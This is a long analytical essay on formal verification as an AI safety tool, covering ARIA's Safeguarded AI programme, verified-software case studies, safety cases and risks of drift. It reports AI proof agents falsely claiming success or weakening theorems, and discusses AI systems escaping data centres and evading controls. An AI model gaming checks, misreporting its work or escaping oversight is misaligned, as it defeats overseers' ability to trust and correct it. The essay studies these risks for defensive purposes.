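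Omohundro considered the lack of precedents some evidence of difficulty, but expected both the need for proofs and the tools for producing them to grow quickly. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but they have mostly made it easier to search for proofs, and Dickson had already expected AI to help with that. The objections were about world models, specifications and data.

Omohundro also argued that engineering models have a firm foundation because physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life. Another participant in the discussion replied that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. They rely on measurements at the scale they care about, because nobody can calculate from particle physics how water freezes under pressure. If so, models can still be useful, but their accuracy depends on experiments, as it does for the wet road and the new chemical reaction.

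### Bounded machines and general-purpose AI

Dickson's objection about incomplete rules is much weaker for a machine with a few known ways to cause harm. For the emergency brake, engineers need to know how well the tyres grip the road, but they don't need a model of the driver's mind. For the reactor, they need to know how quickly heat builds up and escapes. They can measure both, and they can stop using either machine where their measurements don't apply.

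Engineers can also manage missing data in such machines by allowing for errors of a known size. If a sensor may overstate the distance to the wall by half a metre, the monitor can act half a metre earlier. They can't make a similar allowance for the effects of a political message, because nobody knows how large the error might be.

The lack of precedents is a problem even for bounded machines, though Dickson overstates it. Runtime assurance protects real aircraft, and ASTM has published a standard for using it in drones. But Dickson is right that no proof makes a physical machine unconditionally safe. Conditional guarantees are still useful if their conditions usually hold and another system detects when they don't.

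All three objections apply fully to a general-purpose AI that can send messages, write programs and hire people. Another critic in the discussion gave the example of a program that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server by sending it a series of innocent-looking requests. To prove that a program never does this, we would need a specification that covers the weaknesses of every system it might reach. Redesigning our own software doesn't solve the problem, because we can't redesign everyone else's, let alone human bodies or societies.

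Dalrymple and Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticised, both conceded part of this. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023), the document behind ARIA's programme, allowed that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. It suggested using such AI to develop specifications for particular tasks, and then solutions that people can certify. Omohundro acknowledged that an AI system might evade the controls by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place. He said that the safest designs would need all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is as much a political condition as a technical one.

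Engineers can extend monitors to check for more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests whether a command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. But these checks still cover only the requirements that someone thought to specify for a single vehicle. An AI system that controlled ten thousand cars could park them across every road to a hospital without triggering any car's collision monitor.

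## What makes an early application credible?

Suppose a company installs a verified byte limiter in one data centre and announces that its model's weights are now harder to steal. This would be an early application, a limited first use of a transferred method, meant to be useful now and to show whether larger uses are feasible. The announcement alone shouldn't persuade anyone, because the limiter could work as proved while the weights leave through another cable. An engineer, a developer and a regulator would each ask for different further evidence.

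### What each of them would ask for

A sceptical engineer wants a chance to prove the company wrong. Even specialists disagree about whether formal methods are necessary. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 of them whether people can design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 38% answered "definitely" or "probably", and 62% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". Many commented that nobody should call a system trustworthy without objective grounds. By that standard, the engineer must be able to rerun the proof checker, read the specification and attack the running system.

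The developer who would operate the limiter also wants to know whether it would slow down traffic and how much work it would take to repair the proof whenever the code changes. Garavel and colleagues cite a survey of 31 people in aerospace, in which the top three barriers to formal methods came from education, software tools and the industrial environment. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets, provided there is a concrete plan for people to adopt the verified code.

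A regulator has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may have to defend that decision years later. Few regulators employ anyone who can read a Lean proof. Regulators need an argument that connects the theorem to the harm, a review by someone independent of the company, and a way to find out if the system has changed since the review.

### Attacking a partly verified helicopter

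The US defence research agency DARPA produced the kind of evidence an engineer would want. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran from 2012 to 2017 and applied formal methods to vehicles, including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA also paid a team of professional attackers to try to break into the resulting systems.

According to *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016), the attackers could have taken over the original helicopter about as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how the engineers then rebuilt part of the helicopter's software on seL4 in stages. They first ran the existing Linux system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 keeps separate from everything else. They then moved the less trusted software,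 such as the camera's, into its own virtual machine. The change was affordable because most of the old code stayed as it was.

In 2015 the attackers had six weeks and started with full control of the camera's virtual machine. They could crash the virtual machine, but they couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight. In a test flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, hostile camera software and a virus on a maintenance device attacked the helicopter, which completed the flight safely.

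This test was well designed because the attackers started inside the machine, where a real intruder might hope to end up. They therefore tested the separation between components that the proofs were supposed to guarantee. Still, the result shows only that one team failed to find a way through in a limited time. It also can't show how much the proofs contributed, since the engineers reorganised the software at the same time, and separating the camera from the flight controls would have helped even on an unverified kernel. An AI company could copy the design cheaply by giving attackers full control of the software behind a byte limiter and asking them to get more than B bytes out.

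### Where the surviving faults were

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the output. If two versions disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

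CompCert was one of them, but its faults were in different places. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program and had not been proved correct at the time. Another came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although they found such bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's developers fixed the known faults, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong-code bugs.

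Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems in which several servers cooperate over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
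| Verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the connecting code used an internet protocol that sometimes does. One of the tool bugs could make an incorrect program pass verification. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

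Verification still exposes bugs now that AI agents write the proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the standard mathematical description of the RISC-V processor, and one in the software that translates this description into Lean. Other teams also rely on that description, so an error in it can affect proofs unrelated to xv6.

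These results support using proofs, because faults became rare where the proofs applied. They also suggest where to focus testing. An engineer with a week to examine a verified byte limiter should spend most of it on the network driver, the list of cables and the code that resets the counter.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus argue that specifications are now the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, a verification company that sells help with specifications, but their evidence comes mostly from other people's research.

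One way a valid proof can mislead is if the system model doesn't match the program. Researchers asked a Claude model to describe etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of etcd's algorithm. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus report that, on a benchmark of this task, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

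The specification can also fail to match what people want. Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave a model the false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" to translate into Lean. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from a condition that is never true, so the false step became a theorem. Cornish and colleagues found this kind of error in all the specially trained translation models they tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements.

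In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second model review the result helps only partly. When models wrote specifications for programs, the models that judged those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

### Reading the specification

An early application is more credible when people can read what they are asked to trust. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise about 30 pages of new arguments. The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas ten times is common. It revealed that one privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper had claimed. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which needed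 dozens of rounds of review.

Claude's most persistent mistake was to swap the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" is true of most buildings, while "there is a key that opens every lock" is a much stronger statement that looks almost the same in symbols. Claude also defined an attacker who remembered less than a real one would, which made the security theorem weaker than it appeared. Dalal found most of these problems only after building a document that showed each English theorem beside its Lean version. Dalal advises writing the trusted base by hand and using the AI only for proofs.

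Reviewers also need to know which changes deserve their attention. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), the agents could freely change invariants and helper lemmas, because these don't affect the statement being proved. The agents needed a person's approval to change the agreed hardware design or the specification. The researchers then reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand.

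### Testing the specification

Reviewers get tired, so it also makes sense to test a specification, for example by planting a bug in the program and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't exclude that bug.

Suppose a tester puts the original bug back into the block-reading library that Lim and colleagues used as an example. The theorem based on the old fuzz test can still be proved, because that test reads only once, but the theorem based on the replacement test becomes false. Planting the bug therefore reveals the old test's weakness even if no one spots it by inspection.

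A tester could plant a hundred such bugs and count how many make the theorem false. But the count depends on which bugs are planted, and a team could raise its score by choosing obvious ones. Real bugs are more convincing, and the project by Anthropic and Theorem provides some evidence of this kind, because its theorems were false for libraries with hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

Historical bugs combine some of the advantages of both. The tester reintroduces a bug that programmers once made and later fixed, then reruns the verification. This is a demanding test for a security specification, because programmers missed the original bugs despite trying to avoid them. Chaudhuri and colleagues included historical bugs in their evaluation of AlphaProof Code, the system behind the Signal proofs.

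What the tester can conclude depends on how the verification fails. A prover that runs out of time may have failed for an unrelated reason, so the tester should ask for a counterexample or a proof that the property is false. If the aim is to measure how well an AI system finds bugs, a famous bug may give a misleading result because it may have appeared in the system's training data. This matters much less if the aim is to test the specification, because whether the theorem is false for the faulty program doesn't depend on how the AI found the bug.

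Other tests look for theorems that are empty or trivial:

- *Find an example.* For every theorem of the form "if A, then B", show that at least one realistic case satisfies A. This would have caught the translation of 3ˣ = 5.
- *Replace the program with one that does nothing.* If the proof still succeeds, the specification needs a second part. For the byte limiter, this could be that a message goes out whenever it fits within the remaining limit.
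- *Try to prove a contradiction.* If an agent can derive 0 = 1 from the assumptions, every theorem that depends on them is worthless.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a specification is right, but each takes little work now that agents can write the proofs.

The system model needs tests of its own. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. Before attempting any proofs, they ran each translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent, which hadn't written the translation, then had to accept it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code that could be checked, and the project had produced 418 bug reports about Python. Such comparisons find many errors in a model, but the model and the original can still differ on rare inputs.

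A stronger approach is to prove that the program and the model agree. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the rules the Monad blockchain uses to check that users can pay their fees. The team started from a design document, before there was any code, and modelling it exposed a design bug within weeks. Later they proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model, which connected the earlier proof to the running software.

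### Checking the checker

Kleppmann argues that a proof checker is small and itself verified, so getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible. This is a good reason to trust the checker more than the agent, but the argument doesn't cover the software around the checker, which contained two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found.

The usual precaution is to check the proof again with a program written by different people. For example, Lean can export a finished proof in a simple format that independent checkers read. An invalid proof then passes only if both checkers have faults that let it through. But both will accept a meaningless theorem if its proof is valid.

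Agents can also cheat without tampering with the checker, for example by weakening the theorem or adding an unproved assumption. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its agent, CryptoProver, sometimes falsely reported success. The researchers concluded that rules for agents work only if software enforces them. They added automatic gates that reject any change that weakens the claim, enlarges the trusted base or breaks another part of the library. The paper acknowledges that these gates stop only the tricks that somebody anticipated.

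For security software, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) combines proofs with three other checks. The program must reproduce published test results exactly, exchange data with independent implementations such as OpenSSL, and take the same time whatever the secret key is. A proof could succeed even if the standard was misread, because the specification would contain the same mistake, but the program would then probably fail to communicate with OpenSSL.

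### Is "formally verified software" a misleading label?

Keles objects to the phrase partly because outsiders can judge a bug report much more easily than a proof. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the reported case and seeing it fail. A proof is meant to cover every case, so a mistake in any definition, in the system model or in the checker can undermine the whole proof.

Keles also doubts that much of the software people use has a single notion of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can describe exactly, and a user interface to the seat, whose quality depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. We can prove particular properties of a user interface, but "the user interface is correct" has no exact meaning.

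A dispute from early 2026 shows the trouble the label can cause. Symbolic Software (2026) accuses CE Labs, a company known for verified cryptography, of publishing a long statement about formal verification that ignored four of six reported vulnerabilities. It says two of the four were the most serious and affected a library that Signal's code depends on. This is only Symbolic Software's side of the dispute. A public table showing which properties had been proved for which functions might have prevented part of it.

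The best reply to Keles is that reviewers need to examine only the trusted base, which can be small and public. Google DeepMind published the Signal proofs, and a specialist who reviews 100 lines an hour could read their 26,000 trusted lines in six and a half working weeks. Nobody has to read the rest, which would take more than 30 years. Much of the trusted base is also reusable. Many projects can use the same description of the ARM processor, and if one team finds an error in it, the error can be corrected for all of them.

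Keles accepts that a smaller trusted base helps and credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their limits openly, but still considers the trusted base of such projects huge. It includes descriptions of a processor and, in Anthropic's case, of how Linux runs a program. The error in the RISC-V description supports this concern. People have to test such a description against real hardware as well as read it carefully. A project that does both and names the exact property it verifies has met most of Keles's objection, whatever label it uses.

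### How a proof enters a safety case

Regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power often use a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. They list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, which also include experiments, expert judgement and data from operation.

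Suppose the top claim is that no outsider can copy a usable version of a model before the company replaces it six months later. The data centre has the verified limit of 1 gigabyte a day. The safety case might rest on four smaller claims, with chances of error that the company and the regulator have estimated (the numbers here are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
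| At most 1 GB a day passes through the limiter | Formal proof and review of its trusted base | 0.5% |
| No data can leave by another route | Inspection and attack tests | 5% |
| A thief needs at least 250 GB | Compression experiments | 3% |
| The company will replace the model within six months | Past releases and a signed commitment | 2% |

If all four claims are true, the theft takes at least 250 days and the top claim holds. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of error, 10.5%, whether or not the errors are related. If tests alone would have left a 10% chance of error in the first claim, the proof has lowered this bound from 20% to 10.5%. A perfect proof would only lower it to 10%, so the next step should be to improve the inspection of other routes.

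Such percentages are rough, and a regulator shouldn't treat them as measurements. But writing them down shows which claim the conclusion depends on most, and lets the engineer, the developer and the regulator work from the same document when they disagree.

Lee and colleagues note that safety cases for AI need more frequent updates than those for aircraft. Companies often build on a model that someone else maintains and can change without notice, and people discover new capabilities after training. A proof about the limiter still holds when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on what the bytes mean. The compression experiments may no longer apply, since a new model might compress further. The updated safety case therefore has to record which evidence belongs to which version. Lee and colleagues propose software to help developers build these arguments, a second tool for government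 bodies or accredited reviewers to check them, and a registry where auditors can compare versions.

### What to publish

For the byte limiter, a useful publication would include:

1. *The property.* At most 1 gigabyte leaves through the named network port in any 24 hours. The formal statement should appear beside the English one, as in Dalal's document.
2. *The assumptions.* No other device writes to the limiter's memory, its clock is accurate, and a restart doesn't reset the counter. Each assumption needs a named person who checks it and a date for the next check.
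3. *The trusted base.* This means the files themselves, with their length, their exact versions, the names of the reviewers and instructions for rerunning the proof checker on an ordinary computer.
4. *The failed attempts.* These include properties that the team weakened or gave up on, code that it excluded, and planted bugs that the theorem didn't rule out. A team that reports ten proofs may have attempted ten or a thousand, and the next team needs to know which. Andrews and Zhang set a good example by publishing the unfinished share of each part of Python.
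5. *The safety claim.* The company should state which theft the limiter makes harder, by how much, and what other evidence that conclusion needs. It should do so before the work starts, so that outsiders can later tell whether the project still serves its original purpose.

Some of this information would help an attacker, since each assumption is a possible point of attack, and a company may have good reason to keep the wiring of its data centre secret. It could publish the property, the proof and the general assumptions, and show the site-specific details only to the regulator and to the security testers it hires to try to break in.

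## How could the work drift away from safety?

A company can publish all of this and still drift away from safety. Suppose a team sets out to make model weights harder to steal and proves that its byte limiter works. The next job is to find every other route out of the data centre, which is slow and doesn't produce a theorem. Meanwhile, a bank asks for a proof that the limiter never crashes, and a cloud company wants it to run twice as fast. After three years of individually reasonable decisions, the team sells excellent network software, but the weights are as easy to steal as before.

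*Drift* is a project's gradual move from its safety goal to targets that are easier to prove, fund or sell. A team can drift by choosing properties it can prove over those that matter most, or by working on ordinary software quality because its customers want it. It can also make AI more capable while building provers, or let people trust the word "verified" more than they should.

### Choosing what is easy to prove

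A verification team needs a theorem to show at the end of a project, so it has a reason to narrow the question until it can prove an answer. Donaldson describes how the GPUVerify team deliberately aimed to prove only the absence of data races, hoping that a narrow target would allow a highly automatic tool. That choice was sensible because data races are a common source of bugs. With AI, the same approach could lead a team that set out to prove that a model doesn't deceive people to prove only that its answer doesn't change when one pixel does.

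Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, conceded in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research had set out to solve. Programs had often failed, but nearly always because people had analysed the requirements or managed the work badly. Hoare's remark is weaker evidence about security today, because attackers now search for the kind of error that proofs exclude. But it shows that a capable field can work on a problem for a long time before asking how much harm the problem causes.

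*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing tool, suggests threat modelling as a remedy. This means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this is a better use of time than writing a world model and a specification, which only moves the problem because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. A team could also do the threat modelling first and then look for proofs that address the worst items on the list.

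Supporters of easy targets reply that teams have to start somewhere. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA asks for a "tractability ladder", in which early targets are useful in themselves and build the skills needed for harder ones. seL4 is a good precedent, since engineers first proved a small kernel correct and later used it to protect a helicopter. Their argument is convincing only if the team has named the harder target and set a date for attempting it.

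### Following the customers

A proof about software protects people only if someone runs the software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people use it, and the unverified OpenSSL remains far more popular. Applications written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use miTLS.

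Teams have to listen to customers, who often care about things other than safety. Engineers at AWS valued verification partly because it gave them the confidence to make their code faster. When Firefox adopted a verified cryptography library, one obstacle was that the generated code didn't match the house style for things like variable names.

Customers also influence what a team proves. They pay to avoid their own losses, so an AI company's customers may well pay for a proof that other users can't read their prompts. They have less reason to pay for protection against the theft of a model's weights, because most of the harm might fall on strangers.

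These examples show what customers want, but a record of safety projects that lost their purpose by serving customers would be stronger evidence. The market also leaves some important work undone. Everyone who uses OpenSSL would benefit from a verified version, but no single company has a strong reason to pay for one, and most of the burden would fall on the volunteers and staff who maintain it. Grants can fund proofs like this that customers won't pay for.

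### Making AI more capable along the way

Proof checkers are useful for training AI because they check proofs automatically, so training can reinforce whatever led to accepted proofs without human grading. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's post defending the framework, gives an early example of the resulting progress. Success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

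A model trained this way might improve only at formal proofs, or it might also become better at programming and planning. In the second case, a safety project would be helping to build the more powerful systems it is meant to protect people from. Attackers can also use the bugs that provers find.

ARIA warned in 2024 that its machine learning work, if successful, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reduce the risk of accidents. It therefore planned to keep that work in a secure environment, require strict confidentiality from staff and review every release.

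ARIA always intended to publish its other tools openly. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple suggested that leading AI companies could use these tools to train their models in formal reasoning, and argued that a proof checker is much harder for models to cheat than a set of tests. Models that were better at proofs would then make the tools more valuable.

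The best defence of this plan is that AI companies already train models to write proofs, so one more source of exercises changes little. But if the exercises barely improve the models, any safety benefit that depends on better models is also small. A funder can avoid much of this problem by paying for work that AI companies are less likely to do themselves, such as writing specifications of dangerous actions, building independent proof checkers and reviewing trusted bases.

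### Trusting the word "verified"

Even if a team keeps its original target, other people can also misunderstand what it has achieved. For example, a company's board might approve releasing a dangerous model because it runs on "verified infrastructure", even though the proofs don't cover the model.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries known for formal verification. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's encryption. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library converts data into bytes. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in a public dispute with the libraries' maker.

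Cryspen, which Kobeissi calls CE Labs, made the verified code. Bhargavan (2026) replied for the company in February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that Cryspen documents which modules its proofs cover and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The June version of Kobeissi's paper includes the four errors in specifications and proofs, so the second claim now needs at least a qualification.

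Bhargavan also gives figures for the older library that Firefox uses. Its 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which rely on another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, although it is only about 1% as long as the generated code. This is good evidence that the proofs work, and also that people need to know which code the proofs don't cover.

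Kobeissi found the same types of gap in AWS's verified cryptography, but reports that the two companies differed in how clearly they documented the gaps and whether they reran the proofs after each change. Clear documentation and rerunning the proofs are inexpensive remedies. Supporters can also create false confidence before a project begins. Hatfield-Dodds complains about papers that claim too much, and Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, found it puzzling that leading advocates had mostly dismissed the method's known limits.

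### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a useful test case because it has £59 million, started with an ambitious safety goal and now concentrates on cybersecurity. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the beliefs behind the programme, including that people could eventually model everything in the physical and social world on which human flourishing depends.

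The 2024 thesis divided the work into three technical areas, and ARIA designed each one to answer a different sceptic:

- **Scaffolding** would provide languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world.
- **Machine learning** would train AI systems that provably met their specifications. Sceptics said that such systems couldn't compete with ordinary AI.
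- **Applications** would put a system into everyday use at a real organisation. Sceptics said that nobody would choose it.

This came from a plan for international cooperation. Countries and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems could protect people from rogue AI. ARIA used a simple game-theoretic model to work out when such an agreement would be stable, meaning that no participant would gain by being the only one to leave. Stability depended on how long the restrictions lasted and how much of AI's economic value the participants could enjoy in the meantime. ARIA aimed to keep the restrictions under 15 years and give participants more than 5% of that value. The plan therefore included power grids and supply chains to show that people could make money from AI with guarantees.

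| Date | What ARIA did | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Opened the first call, for work on scaffolding | £3.5 million |
| 2025 | Invited bids to run the machine learning area until the end of 2027 | £18 million |
| November 2025 | Announced that it had stopped the selection and would expand the tools instead | The same £18 million |
| Early 2026 | Dropped the next funding round for applications such as grids and supply chains | Not stated |
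| May 2026 | Published a new thesis and opened a call for proofs in cybersecurity | £20 million |

The sum for the first call comes from ARIA (2024), and the timetable for the machine learning area comes from ARIA (2025). The cybersecurity call offers three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify important software. A separate "Red Team" spends one week in every eight attacking what they build.

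ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its main reason for cancelling the machine learning area. Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and thought the agency would probably have chosen none of the applicants. AI was also changing society sooner than expected, so the programme needed quicker results, and software projects provide feedback faster than physical ones.

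ARIA later added that it had originally thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director.

### Did ARIA's programme drift?

Software, the new target, is easier to prove things about than a power grid because a program has a precise meaning, whereas proofs about a grid need a world model. Software is also easier to sell, which matters because ARIA wants each Blue Team to have a credible route to adoption and may reassign the commercial rights if a team takes no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing.

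ARIA will judge the teams on nine criteria, including the precision of the specification and the performance of the software. None mentions AI as a source of danger, although the call as a whole presents attackers who use AI as the main threat. Only one of the call's four areas of particular interest, software that serves AI models, concerns protecting AI systems themselves. The others are critical infrastructure, widely used software such as browsers, and proof checkers.

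There is also good evidence against calling this drift. ARIA gave up an £18 million project that it no longer thought worthwhile, whereas a drifting programme would more likely have found a new use for the same team. ARIA publicly attributed the decision more to changes in the world than to the difficulty of the proofs. Making society more resilient to rogue AI was already one of the aims in the 2024 thesis.

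Most importantly, some of the applications that ARIA dropped were further from AI safety than cybersecurity is. ARIA describes one early project, led by the start-up HASH, that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. It aims to cut costs and deliver more medicines on time. This is useful, but it would have reduced the danger from advanced AI mainly by helping to show that a restrictive agreement was affordable. Most of that benefit disappears if nobody is likely to sign the agreement. Better cybersecurity helps without any agreement, including against models that anyone can download.

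ARIA's change of target was justified, but it moved the work away from an important goal of the 2024 programme, which was to limit what a powerful AI system does in the world. The 2026 programme mainly aims to make computer systems harder to break into, and success at that would be poor evidence of progress on the earlier goal. ARIA still hopes to extend its tools to controllers and physical systems later.

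The work could still drift away from safety because Blue Teams choose a new target after every eight-week cycle. This suits a fast-moving field, but small, sensible changes could easily add up to a large shift. ARIA has to approve each target, so it can prevent this by comparing every new target with a fixed safety goal instead of with the previous target.

### The case that software security is AI safety

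AI systems now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter promoting ARIA's call, mentions reports of thousands more and compares the effort now needed to preparing computers for the year 2000. People still have to understand each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it.

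Defenders who only fix individual flaws are at a disadvantage, because an attacker may need just one that they missed. Suppose a system has 100 such flaws, and the defenders independently fix each one with the same probability:

| Chance of fixing each flaw | Chance that no flaw remains |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A proof can exclude a whole class of flaws at once, including those nobody has found. ARIA makes this argument for what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a system. The code's possible behaviour is bounded, so if a proof shows that it stays within a sound specification, these attacks have nothing to exploit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that an AI system that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers as to defenders. A finished proof mostly helps defenders, even if the AI system that wrote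 it could help both.

Software security also matters if the attacker is an AI system acting on its own. The same defence concerns systems that could copy themselves out of a data centre and spread like malware. Unless somebody gives such a system access, it has to exploit a flaw to get out and more flaws to take over other machines. A verified barrier works whatever the system is trying to do, even if its developer took no precautions.

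### What secure software leaves open

ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that rely on methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. AI can help with those too, and attackers may use them more as software becomes harder to break.

A more basic objection is that secure software carries out any command from a user who has permission to give it. If a company allows an agent to delete backups, a verified database will correctly delete them when the agent tells it to. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that the framework aims to contain a highly advanced AI system while still getting useful information out of it, without trying to shape the system's goals. The framework also isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe.

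Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. People will keep using general AI systems wherever they outperform ordinary programs, and the risks will remain. Restricting AI to giving advice doesn't solve this, since anyone can write a short loop that asks the AI for the best next action, carries it out and asks again.

Better security could increase some risks. ARIA hopes its guarantees will let people use AI in areas that now need constant human supervision. If a proof covers the code but not the AI system's decisions, removing the supervisor may remove the only check on those decisions.

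The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked both kinds of work above formal verification, with rules for what agents may do third in importance and AI that writes more secure code fifth. Formal verification, as they described it, prevents specific dangerous actions by AI, such as copying data out without permission, so it overlaps with the rules for agents.

The two sides are mostly talking about different harms. Secure software is a safety measure when an AI system or its user has to break into something to cause harm, but it does little when the AI system already has the access it needs. A project can reasonably call its work AI safety if it names a harm that depends on a break-in and shows that its proof makes that harm less likely.

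### Four questions for a funder

A funder could ask any verification project the following questions before paying for it, and again each year:

1. **Which safety claim fails without this proof?** The answer should name a serious harm. If tests already support the claim well enough, or the claim would fail even with the proof, the money will do more good elsewhere.
2. **Would the market have paid for it anyway?** If a company would have paid for the same proof two years later, the grant buys only two years of protection.
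3. **Does it hold if the AI is the adversary?** The team should assume that the AI system has read the proof and will choose whatever output does the most damage.
4. **What result would end the project?** The team should write this down before it starts, since almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

Applied to four applications, the questions might have these answers:

| Application | Safety claim that needs the proof | Would the market pay? | If the AI is the adversary | Result that would end the project |
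|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source libraries | Nobody can take over a program by sending it a malformed file | Partly. AI companies already pay for some proofs, but many maintainers can't | Holds for any input, but not if the AI already has access | After two years, major users still run the unverified version |
| Inference serving | Nobody can read another user's data or hide stolen weights in the answers | Probably for users' privacy, less so for theft that mainly harms outsiders | Holds for any output, but not for timing leaks or physical attacks | Attackers repeatedly get out more data than the limit, or the server is too slow to use |
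| Agent permissions | An agent can't take a listed harmful action, whatever its model outputs | Yes for ordinary business rules, less so for rules that protect human oversight | Holds if every action passes through the gateway, but not for harm done by permitted actions | In tests of whole tasks, agents cause the same harm by other routes |
| Collision avoidance | An AI controller can't steer a vehicle into an obstacle that its sensors detect | Mostly. Manufacturers and regulators already want this | Holds if the AI can't alter the monitor or its sensors, but covers only collisions | Real sensors and brakes often fall outside the assumed limits |

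Verifying agent permissions is the strongest candidate for safety funding, as long as the grant pays for rules that businesses wouldn't write for themselves, such as rules that prevent an agent from switching off its own monitoring or copying model weights. A shop has its own use for a proof that an agent never exceeds its refund limit, and can pay for it.

For inference serving, a funder should focus on preventing weight theft and leave ordinary privacy to the companies that sell the service. The two can't always be separated, because a single proof about the server's answers may help with both.

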